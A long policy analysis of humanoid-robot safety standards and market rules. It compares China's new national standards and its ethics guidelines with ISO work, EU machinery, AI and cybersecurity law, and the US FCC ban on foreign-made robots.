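In the identity system that TC08 developed, each robot's number will have 29 characters: two for the country, four for the company, six for the model and 17 for the individual robot, according to the Beijing Municipal Government. The country code would make it fairly easy for other countries to adopt the format.

| Chinese document | Status in early December 2026 | Effect |
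|---|---|---|
| Standards system (February) | Published | Plan of subjects |
| Guideline for at least 100 standards (August) | Draft, comment period over | Plan with a target |
| Six national standards (October) | Approved, effective 1 April 2027 | Recommended |
| Ethics guidelines (30 November) | Issued | Guidance for research and development |
| Nine national standards (2 December) | Proposed projects, open for comment | Mandatory if completed |

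### What the six national standards measure

China approved work on its first national humanoid standards in April 2025, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *China's First National Standards for Humanoid Robots Approved for Development* (2025), and announced the six finished standards about 18 months later. ISO is allowing twice as long for ISO 25785-1. The comparison is somewhat unfair to ISO, because a national body does not need other countries' agreement, and minimum performance is probably easier to agree on than acceptable risk.

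Five of the standards set technical requirements: general rules, environmental perception, decision-making and planning, motion control, and task operation. The sixth covers platforms for testing robots in simulation, so that different companies can run the same virtual test. Beijing Daily gives some of the values:

| What the standards measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Updates on the robot's own joints and posture | At least 200 a second |
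| Accuracy in extracting and combining information | At least 95% |
| Success in gripping rigid objects with one arm | At least 90% |
| Success in gripping soft or fragile objects | At least 85% |
| Load the robot should be able to move | At least 15 kg |
| Top stable walking speed, unloaded on a level floor | At least 1 metre per second |
| Speed near people | Suggested maximum of 0.5 metres per second |

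Only the last value directly limits a danger. The others are minimum capabilities, and some of them can make a robot more dangerous. A robot walking at the required 1 metre per second has four times the kinetic energy it has at 0.5 metres per second. A 15 kg load that falls one metre releases about 147 joules, and a lifting test does not measure how often the robot drops the load.

Other capabilities help safety indirectly. For example, a robot that frequently updates its information about its joints is more likely to recover from a stumble. But E Lei, whose organisation led the drafting of the motion-control part, told Beijing Daily that a robot below 200 updates a second can hardly move, or moves awkwardly. Requiring at least 200 therefore excludes robots that would not be useful anyway. E describes the standard's values as minimums.

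The standard's minimum success rate for gripping is also low compared with what factories want. A robot that just met it would fail to grip 100 of every 1,000 rigid objects. The sample factory entry in the June deployment notice requires a success rate of at least 99% for a different task, which allows at most ten failures in 1,000 attempts.

Robot makers helped write these standards. Unitree, UBTech, Xiaomi's robotics business, Daimon Robotics and Pujiang National Laboratory worked on the perception standard, according to Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026). Daimon specialises in sensors that use cameras to detect touch, and Gasgoo reports that the group incorporated experience with such sensors into the standard. This may be a sensible use of expertise, but it could also favour Daimon if buyers came to expect that type of sensor.

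The standards for testing safety are less advanced. China has started work on a separate series of national test methods for humanoids, according to *人形机器人试验方法系列国家标准编制工作启动* in Securities Times. Simulation can safely repeat the same stumble thousands of times, but a laboratory still has to check that real robots fall the same way.

### The ethics guidelines and the nine mandatory proposals

On 30 November 2026 China's science ministry issued ethics guidelines for research and development of intelligent robots. Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026) reports that, under the guidelines, robots should carry a clear sign that they are robots and should not imitate human identity in ways that could deceive people. Developers should also prevent over-reliance and emotional manipulation, especially in robots for children, older people and people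 with disabilities.

The guidelines also call for people to be able to suspend, adjust or terminate a robot's operation. A legged humanoid may fall when it loses power, so developers need a technical standard that defines safe termination.

Two days later MIIT published *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示* (2026), a notice proposing nine mandatory national standards. Comments are open from 3 to 9 December on whether to begin these projects, so MIIT has not yet set any mandatory limit on how fast a humanoid may move or how hard it may hit someone.

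Stan (2026) reports in *Humanoid robot ethics standard* that the nine standards cover electrical safety, mechanical safety, chargers, electromagnetic compatibility, cryptography, sensitive personal data, data recording, management of the whole robot, and ethics. Falls and collisions would fit best under mechanical safety. The data recording standard could help investigators find out what a robot was doing before an injury, depending on what it requires makers to record.

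News coverage has focused on the ethics standard, which would apply to humanoids that work closely with people, including in homes, care and public services. It would require robots to identify themselves as robots for as long as they are on, and to have a single control for turning off their emotional mode. Robots would not be allowed to encourage users to become emotionally dependent on them, and users would have to confirm intimate physical contact in advance, according to Xinhua. Robots would have to encrypt biometric data, and a scrapped robot's data would have to be unrecoverable.

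These rules address a gap, since a robot can harm someone without touching them. But some will be hard to apply in care. An older person with dementia may be unable to give meaningful consent each time a robot helps them out of bed, and a care home may value friendly behaviour that officials regard as excessive companionship.

The nine projects have an 18-month cycle, according to AiSeek's *China’s humanoid-robot draft proposes one-touch emotional-mode control* (2026). If MIIT starts them in January 2027, it could finish the texts in July 2028, the month ISO 25785-1 is due. Makers would then need time to comply. China's battery standard took effect about 15 months after its release, and the same interval would make the humanoid standards binding in October 2029. Even if production stayed at 100,000 a year from 2026, Chinese makers would have built about 375,000 humanoids by then.

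The proposals still change the direction of Chinese standards work. TC08's founding plan assigned safety to preliminary research, while MIIT now wants binding rules on electrical and mechanical hazards. MIIT announced the proposals less than six months after the Xinjiang accident, but neither the notice nor the news reports attribute them to the accident.

### Where Chinese and ISO texts agree

China has long used ISO's robot standards. GB/T 36530 is based on ISO 13482, which covers personal care robots, and GB/T 36008 is based on ISO/TS 15066, the specification for robots that work beside people. The definition of a robot in China's 2025 vocabulary, quoted in the commerce ministry's export guide *出口商品技术指南* (2026), is almost a translation of ISO's.

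Exports give China a reason to continue. The guide describes technical trade barriers as one of the main challenges for companies selling abroad. It puts Chinese robot exports at $1.74 billion in 2025, up 52% from the previous year, with about a quarter going to Europe. That total covers all kinds of robots and does not show how many humanoids China exports, because customs had no separate category for "intelligent bionic robots" until January 2026.

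The six new Chinese standards hardly conflict with ISO 25785-1 so far, because they test abilities such as gripping and lifting, while the ISO standard covers hazards such as falling and losing power. A robot could therefore meet either without meeting the other. Its maker could test for both, at some extra cost.

Chinese and ISO standards are more likely to conflict over contact with people. China's suggested limit of 0.5 metres per second is the same for every robot, whereas ISO's existing contact limits depend on the force and pressure a person would feel. A rigid humanoid of average weight could stay within the Chinese limit and still exceed the ISO limit if it walked into someone's chest. Even a 35 kg robot would transfer about 2.3 joules at that speed, against a limit of about 1.6. A light, well-padded robot might meet the ISO limit while moving faster than China suggests.

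MIIT could avoid such a conflict by basing its mechanical safety standard on ISO 25785-1, or by bringing its test results to Working Group 12 before the ISO text is final. The timetables are similar enough to allow this, but the two sides could also finish different tests at about the same time. Makers and laboratories would then have invested in both.

The ISO draft covers only humanoids in factories, which leaves China room to write the first standards for a large part of the field. The proposed Chinese ethics standard is mainly for homes, care and public services. ISO's revision of its service-robot standard covers physical safety in those places, but no ISO project described here deals mainly with emotional dependence.

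### Is China proposing its own texts to ISO?

There are some signs that China wants to turn its standards into international ones. The Beijing news site Qianlong reported in November 2026 that China was leading the development of 29 international standards for AI as a whole, not humanoids specifically.

ISO's and China's work on humanoid standards overlaps most clearly in training data. In April 2026, ISO began studying a working draft of ISO 26264-1, on datasets for humanoids. The draft covers quality, security and privacy for robots in industry, services and medicine. China has a national series on humanoid datasets, and Gasgoo reports that the part on whole-body movement has opened for public comment. The similarity suggests Chinese involvement in the ISO project, but ISO's public entry does not name the country that proposed it.

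China has good reasons to start with data standards. Its training centres have recorded a great deal of robot movement, and a common international format would make those recordings easier to use and sell. Data standards also cause fewer disputes than fall tests over how much injury is acceptable. Getting a data standard adopted would give Chinese experts experience and contacts in ISO, though it would not by itself make robots safer.

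### Who wins in standards bodies

The political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli argue in *The New Global Rulers* (2011) that writing international standards is political as well as technical, because a company whose products already fit a new standard avoids the cost of changing them. Companies gain most when they learn about a proposal early and their country presents a single position.

Büthe and Mattli find that Europe's national systems, each with one recognised standards body, helped companies influence ISO standards better than the American system did. The United States has many competing standards organisations, and American companies often heard about ISO proposals too late to influence them. A large market or advanced technology did not make up for this. Their evidence comes mainly from American and European companies, so applying it to China is an extrapolation.

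China has some of the advantages they describe. One body represents it in ISO, and MIIT can convene the leading makers. But its domestic work is less unified than it looks. The national robotics committee manages the perception standard, TC08 writes sector standards, and another national committee, SC42, covers AI. SESEC expects TC08 to complicate existing competition with SC42. One official, Sun Chuanxing, is both a deputy secretary-general of TC08 and the main contact for SC42's group on embodied AI, which should help the two committees coordinate.

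More than half the members of China's TC08 committee come from companies, all of them Chinese-owned. A foreign robot maker with a factory in China may therefore first see a sector standard when it opens for comment, after Unitree and Agibot have spent months discussing it. By then the standard's main choices are difficult to change.

### Makers' influence and makers' knowledge

Critics of industry-led standards worry about capture, in which companies write the rules meant to control them in their own favour. TC08's membership gives some grounds for this worry. Of the 76 people in SESEC's *List of Members of the First Standardization Technical Committee on Humanoid Robots* (2026), 40 work for companies, including five humanoid innovation centres. Another 14 are from universities, and most of the rest are from research institutes.

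No committee member's listed employer is a trade union, consumer group, insurer or care provider. The committee includes likely robot users, such as China Southern Power Grid and the online retailer JD.com, which have a reason to protect their own workers but less reason to consider members of the public, such as a child at an amusement park. The public can comment on drafts, but few people will know enough about robot joints or sensors to challenge a maker's figures.

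Capture can produce demanding standards as well as weak ones. Large members could support expensive tests because smaller competitors cannot afford them, just as large battery suppliers could benefit from China's strict fire rule. These tests might make robots safer, reduce the number of competitors, or require companies to pay for a certificate that has little to do with preventing injuries.

The case for involving makers is that they know how their robots fail. Agility learned from its own robots that losing the connection to an external safety controller could cause a fall, while an outside expert might have recommended that controller as an obvious improvement. E Lei says the values in the Chinese standards came from repeated discussions with leading companies, start-ups and users, who can tell the drafters which requirements are achievable.

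Makers' engineers can estimate how often a robot will fall in a corridor, but the workers and residents who use that corridor have a stronger claim than the company selling the robot to decide whether one injury in 100,000 hours is tolerable. TC08 could give those people seats alongside its engineers and require makers to share their records of falls and near misses with the whole committee.

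## Market access laws and security bans on robots

Countries can influence foreign robots through their markets as well as through standards committees. A maker that wants to sell in the European Union has to follow EU law wherever its factory is, and building all its robots to EU requirements may be cheapest. The United States now bars new models of most foreign-made mobile robots on security grounds, so a foreign maker cannot sell a barred model there just by making it safer.

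### How one market's rules spread

California set stricter limits on car exhaust than other American states, and carmakers met them to keep the state's buyers. Other states later adopted similar limits. In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel called this the "California effect". He also found that companies that had already adapted sometimes supported strict rules at home. German carmakers that sold cleaner cars in the United States had less to fear from tighter European limits than their French and Italian competitors did.

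The effect is strongest when a rule applies to the product itself. A country can refuse to import a car with dirty exhaust, but it has much less control over how a foreign factory treats its workers. The country also needs enough buyers to make compliance worthwhile.

In *The Brussels Effect* (2020), the legal scholar Anu Bradford explains why companies outside Europe often follow EU rules. She gives five conditions for this to happen, and humanoids meet only some of them.

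| Bradford's condition | Humanoids in the EU |
|---|---|
| The market is too large to give up | Europe took about a quarter of China's robot exports in 2025, but that covers all kinds of robots |
| Regulators can enforce their rules | Authorities can order unsafe machines off the market, but have no standard test for balance |
| Regulators want strict rules | The law sets broad safety duties and few numerical limits |
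| The rules cover buyers who cannot easily move away | A European factory or household cannot avoid EU law by buying elsewhere |
| One version costs less than two | Often true of hardware, less true of software |

The last condition may fail for the largest makers, which may find it cheaper to build a separate European version. Suppose EU rules add $400 of parts to each robot, while a separate version costs $3 million a year in extra engineering, testing and stock. Using the European design everywhere would then be cheaper only for makers that sell fewer than 7,500 robots a year outside Europe. A maker that sells 20,000 would spend $8 million on the extra parts, so it would do better to build two versions. By increasing sales at home, China's deployment programmes could therefore weaken Europe's influence over China's largest makers.

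Robot makers can vary software between countries more easily than hardware. DJI removed its drone geofence one region at a time, and a robot maker could set a lower walking speed for Europe at almost no cost. European rules are therefore more likely to improve the brakes, padding and sensors on robots sold elsewhere than to lower those robots' speed limits.

### What a maker must do to sell in the EU

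Three sets of EU requirements matter most for humanoids, and they start at different times.

| Requirements | When they apply | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 | Physical safety and control systems |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting since September 2026, the rest from 11 December 2027 | Software flaws and security updates |
| AI requirements for machinery | By 2 August 2028 | AI that performs a safety function |

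The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces a 2006 directive. It excludes machines specially designed for temporary research use in laboratories, which may tempt makers to sell a general-purpose humanoid as a research model. It also excludes household appliances covered by EU law on radio or low-voltage equipment. A home humanoid with Wi-Fi is radio equipment, and its maker could argue that it is also a household appliance. If that argument succeeded, the robot would still have to be safe, but under rules that cover moving machinery in much less detail.

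Makers may show a non-compliant robot at a trade fair or demonstration if a visible sign says that it does not comply. The regulation also requires adequate measures to protect people at these events. A show like the one at the park in Xinjiang, which let a child stand within reach of a kicking robot, would presumably fail that requirement.

#### Self-declaration or an outside test

To sell a machine, the maker assesses its risks, designs it to meet the regulation's essential health and safety requirements, and documents how the design meets them. The maker then signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark. The maker does all of this itself if Annex I of the regulation does not list the type of machine. Humanoids are not listed as a type, so self-declaration is normally enough.

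Part A of Annex I lists six categories that always need an outside assessment. One, according to a European Parliament summary, is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. Another is machinery with a safety system of this kind built in, but the outside assessment then covers only that system. The assessor, called a notified body, can examine a sample robot, approve the maker's whole quality system or check each unit.

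The regulation's definitions do not include "self-evolving". The term clearly covers a system that keeps learning on the customer's floor. It is less clear whether it covers a balance controller that learned in simulation and whose settings the maker froze before sale. If it does not, the maker can approve the most important safety function of a walking robot without outside examination, even though a frozen network is also hard to predict on an unfamiliar floor.

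#### While no standard covers balance

Without a harmonised standard for balancing robots, the maker of an unlisted machine cannot rely on a presumption of conformity, but this alone does not trigger an outside test. Ahmadi and Haas (2026), of the law firm Taylor Wessing, write that makers must still assess risks against current technical standards, and should consider the state of science and technology to avoid liability. A maker of humanoids could use existing limits for contact with people, but would have to design its own test for falls. ISO's standard for balancing robots is not due until July 2028, 18 months after the regulation takes effect.

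The European Commission could fill the gap by writing "common specifications", which give the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard. It may do this only if the European standards bodies have refused its request for a standard, missed the deadline or delivered an unsuitable text, and if it expects no suitable standard within a reasonable time.

Alternatively, the Commission could add humanoids to Part A. A lack of harmonised standards and uncertainty about how to assess the risks of a new technology both count in favour of this. But the Commission must first find a serious inherent risk, and the evidence it considers includes at least four years of accident data. Few humanoids have been in use that long. EU countries submit this data every five years, next in 2030. Any of them can raise a concern sooner, which obliges the Commission to make an assessment.

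A customer who retrains a robot can become its legal manufacturer and have to assess it again if the retraining creates a new hazard and calls for extra protection. An update that the original maker had planned does not count as such a "substantial modification", so makers have a reason to describe future updates broadly in their original documents.

#### AI and cybersecurity

The European Union amended the AI Act in July 2026 so that most of its rules no longer apply directly to machinery. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) cites a vision system that detects people as an example of the AI concerned, and notes that the final effect depends on what the Commission writes. The change was contentious for a long time, according to KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

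*AI omnibus* (2026), a statement by the industry association DIGITALEUROPE, estimates that a typical small manufacturer saves up to €600,000 in the first year because it no longer has to go through two assessments. That money could pay for a good deal of testing. The drawback is that for about 18 months the Machinery Regulation applies without the AI Act's detailed requirements.

The requirements that the Commission has to carry over from the AI Act include its articles on reporting serious incidents, keeping logs and monitoring products after sale. The reporting requirement could be particularly useful for humanoids, because from August 2028 makers of some robots could have to report injuries that today become public only if someone films them.

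A home robot that counts as radio equipment would apparently stay under the AI Act itself, because the amendment moved only machinery. The Act also exempts existing models. If a maker has lawfully sold at least one unit before the rules apply, it can keep selling that model without extra obligations until it significantly changes the design. This gives makers a reason to start selling new models before the deadline, and perhaps to delay improvements afterwards.

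The Cyber Resilience Act covers nearly all products that contain software and connect to a network. Makers must fix security flaws throughout a support period, normally at least five years, and warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw. For most products, makers can declare compliance themselves. The duty to provide updates would help owners of cheap humanoids, whose makers might otherwise stop supporting a model once a newer one came out. Owners may still lose updates if the maker goes bankrupt.

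### Sales in the United States and China

No American agency has to approve a humanoid's physical safety before an ordinary sale. OSHA regulates employers, who must keep workplaces free of recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious injury. It has no standard specifically for humanoids. National robot standards such as R15.06 and R15.08 are voluntary, but OSHA can use them as evidence that an employer should have known about a danger. Companies must promptly tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission about defects in home robots that could create a substantial hazard.

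Product liability provides much of the remaining pressure on makers to build safe robots. An injured worker usually cannot sue the employer, who pays compensation through insurance, but can sue the robot's maker. Following a voluntary standard helps the maker in court but does not guarantee a win. A large judgment is a greater threat to a company with American assets than to one that sells through a small importer, so this pressure is probably weakest on the foreign makers of the cheapest robots.

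China has no mandatory safety standard for humanoids yet, as the nine that MIIT proposed in December 2026 have not been adopted. Humanoids also do not appear to need China Compulsory Certification before sale. The Product Quality Law does require products to be free of unreasonable danger to people, and makers are liable for injuries caused by defects. But without a binding test, a court has to decide after an injury whether the danger was unreasonable.

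### What makers' certificates cover

Agibot advertises its A2 as the first humanoid with certificates for China, the EU and the United States. The company lists China's voluntary CR mark for robots, CE marks under EU machinery and radio law, and FCC authorisation.

| Mark | Who decides | What it mainly covers |
|---|---|---|
| CE mark for machinery | The maker, for unlisted machines | General safety requirements for machines |
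| CE mark for radio equipment | Usually the maker | Radio use, electrical safety and some cybersecurity |
| FCC authorisation | The FCC or a body it recognises | Radio emissions |
| CR mark | A Chinese certification body, at the maker's request | Electrical and mechanical safety, and electromagnetic compatibility |

Prather and Keller found no standard fall test for humanoids, so none of these marks shows that a robot has passed one. FCC authorisation does not cover whether the robot might hit someone. Laboratories also sell "CE certificates" for machines that do not legally need one. These certificates can reflect careful work by the laboratory, but they do not replace the maker's own declaration.

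Agility's claim that Digit's safety controller supports performance level d is narrower and more informative, but it does not cover how well the robot detects people. Buyers cannot easily check such claims because the EU has no public register of manufacturers' declarations. They have to ask the manufacturer for the declaration and check which standards, robot model and software version it covers.

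### The American ban and other restrictions

On 28 July 2026 the FCC added foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List, seven months after adding foreign drones. As with drones, new models covered by the listing cannot get the FCC authorisation they need for sale in the United States. The United States is thus using an approval process meant for radio signals to restrict robots on security grounds.

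According to Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026), the FCC's ban covers mobile ground robots that weigh more than 4.4 pounds (2 kg), operate at a distance from a person, and have sensors, software and a data connection of at least 200 kilobits per second. These include humanoids, four-legged robots, warehouse vehicles and larger household robots. Fixed industrial robots are exempt.

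A robot counts as foreign-produced unless it is made in an American factory and American parts make up more than 65% of the cost of its components, a threshold that rises to 75% in 2029. Parts from allied countries do not count as American. A humanoid with $40,000 of parts therefore needs more than $26,000 of American ones, and more than $30,000 from 2029. If its maker imports $16,000 of joint motors, the robot counts as foreign even if an American company designed and assembled it.

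Makers can apply to the Department of War for an exemption until 1 January 2028. They must disclose their ownership and suppliers, and state how many people they will hire, how much factory space they will add and how much they will invest in the United States. The conditions Sidley describes concern security and domestic production, and do not include a test of whether the robot injures people.

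Models that already had FCC authorisation can stay on sale, but Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) says any new model or variant needs its own authorisation. Until at least January 2029, the FCC gives general permission for software updates that reduce harm to American consumers, but not for hardware changes. In October 2026 it approved hardware changes to an already authorised robot for the first time, according to *Covered List Roundup* from the law firm Wiley. The approval went to Intel for factory robots, according to TechRadar's *The FCC has started to ban gadgets with 'foreign surveillance chips' inside*. As with drones, a foreign maker may therefore find it easier to keep selling an old model than to add a better sensor or brake.

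Congress and the president have also taken up the issue:

| Measure | Status | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| FCC listing | In force since 28 July 2026 | No new foreign models without an exemption |
| Ban on military use of Chinese robots | Passed by the House in July 2026 | Would stop the armed forces from using them |
| GUARD Act | Introduced in June 2026, House hearing in July | Would require security reviews of humanoids and four-legged robots from China and other adversaries |
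| Tariffs on robots and industrial machinery | Trade talks since October 2026 | No new tariff for now |

*US eyes ban on Chinese humanoid robots as US-China tech rivalry intensifies* (Chen, 2026) reported the House vote on military use. The GUARD Act would automatically restrict robots that no agency had reviewed within a year, according to *US lawmakers target Chinese robots over security fears* (IANS, 2026). The FCC listing has already achieved much of what the bill's sponsors wanted, and goes further by covering every foreign country.

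The tariff question began with a Commerce Department investigation in September 2025, which found that American factories could not make enough robots and industrial machines to meet demand. The investigation led to the White House's *Adjusting Imports of Robotics, Industrial Machinery, and Their Parts and Components* (2026), a proclamation of 28 October. The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 reports that President Trump chose 180 days of trade talks, lasting until late April 2027, over immediate tariffs. *Robot imports ‘threaten to impair the national security’, Trump says* (Stan, 2026) adds that tariffs remain possible after that.

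The EU laws on machinery, AI and cybersecurity apply to robots from every country. The Machinery Regulation bars member states from blocking a compliant robot for reasons the regulation covers, but it leaves them some room to restrict one on national security grounds.

### The security reasons

The government's main concern is that a networked robot can observe people and act on remote instructions. The FCC (2026) quotes a finding by security agencies that foreign powers could use robots' data for surveillance or "remotely commandeer the robots". A compromised humanoid in a home or power station could do more harm than a compromised phone because it has hands as well as cameras and microphones. Sidley reports that the agencies' finding rests partly on a flaw discovered in 2026 that exposed camera feeds and floor plans from thousands of household robots.

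Ordinary safety testing cannot remove the risk that a hostile government will make a company misuse its robots, because the company can change the software after the test. The Cyber Resilience Act makes careless companies fix flaws in their products, but it protects less against a company that has to obey a hostile government. Buyers who cannot judge how a maker will behave in future have some reason to avoid that maker altogether.

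Dependence on Chinese parts and support is a separate concern, as it was with drones. Chan (2026), in *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security*, puts China's share of the humanoid market at roughly 85%. According to IANS's *US lawmakers target Chinese robots over security* (2026), Michael Robbins, who heads a trade association for makers of uncrewed vehicles, told a House hearing that China was repeating its drone strategy and that the humanoid market was still new. Acting early avoids the problem American police forces had when they lost access to new models of drones they already depended on.

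The public case for the ban is weaker on why it has to be so broad. It bans South Korean and German robots on the same terms as Chinese ones, although the espionage argument mainly concerns adversaries. The Commerce Department's rule on connected cars is narrower, targeting links to China or Russia and phasing in its prohibitions over several years. The wider ban makes more sense as a way to build up American industry. Representative John Moolenaar, who sponsored the GUARD Act, combines the security and industrial aims. Ripon Advance's *GUARD Act offered by Moolenaar, Obernolte targets robot imports* (2026) quotes him accusing Chinese makers both of building in backdoors and of using subsidies to bankrupt American rivals. AP's *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (2026) reports that China called the ban protectionist.

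### How exclusion weakens the pull of a market

Market access gives a foreign maker a reason to improve safety only if better safety can earn it sales. Suppose a system for detecting people costs $3 million to develop, and buyers in both the United States and Europe insist on it. A maker that expects to sell 600 robots a year in the United States and 500 in Europe, at a profit of $4,000 each, would earn $4.4 million in the first year. Without the American sales it would earn only $2 million, and might decide to sell at home without the system. Excluding a maker from one market can therefore also weaken another market's influence on the safety of its robots.

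The United States had few safety laws that foreign makers had to meet, so the ban mostly removes the influence of demanding customers and the courts. This loss may still matter, because Chinese makers will now rarely sell new models to strict customers like those Agility learned from. The ban also weakens Vogel's second step, because Chinese makers with no American sales have less reason to ask MIIT for rules that match American ones.

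The ban could improve safety at American companies. Kangyuxiao Li, an analyst at Morningstar, told Chan that it protects them from potential price competition. A maker with a healthy margin can afford more testing, but it may spend the money on something else. Solar panels from the protected American market had some of the highest defect rates that Kiwa PI Berlin found. The ban also gives American makers a reason to choose parts by country of origin, even when a foreign brake or force sensor is better.

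Li does not expect the ban to slow China's development of humanoids much, because Chinese makers have a large home market and can sell to other countries. Europe is therefore now the more important source of outside pressure on their safety practices. A late or vague European standard would remove much of that pressure, because a maker that can declare its own robot safe using a fall test it designed may have to change very little to sell there.
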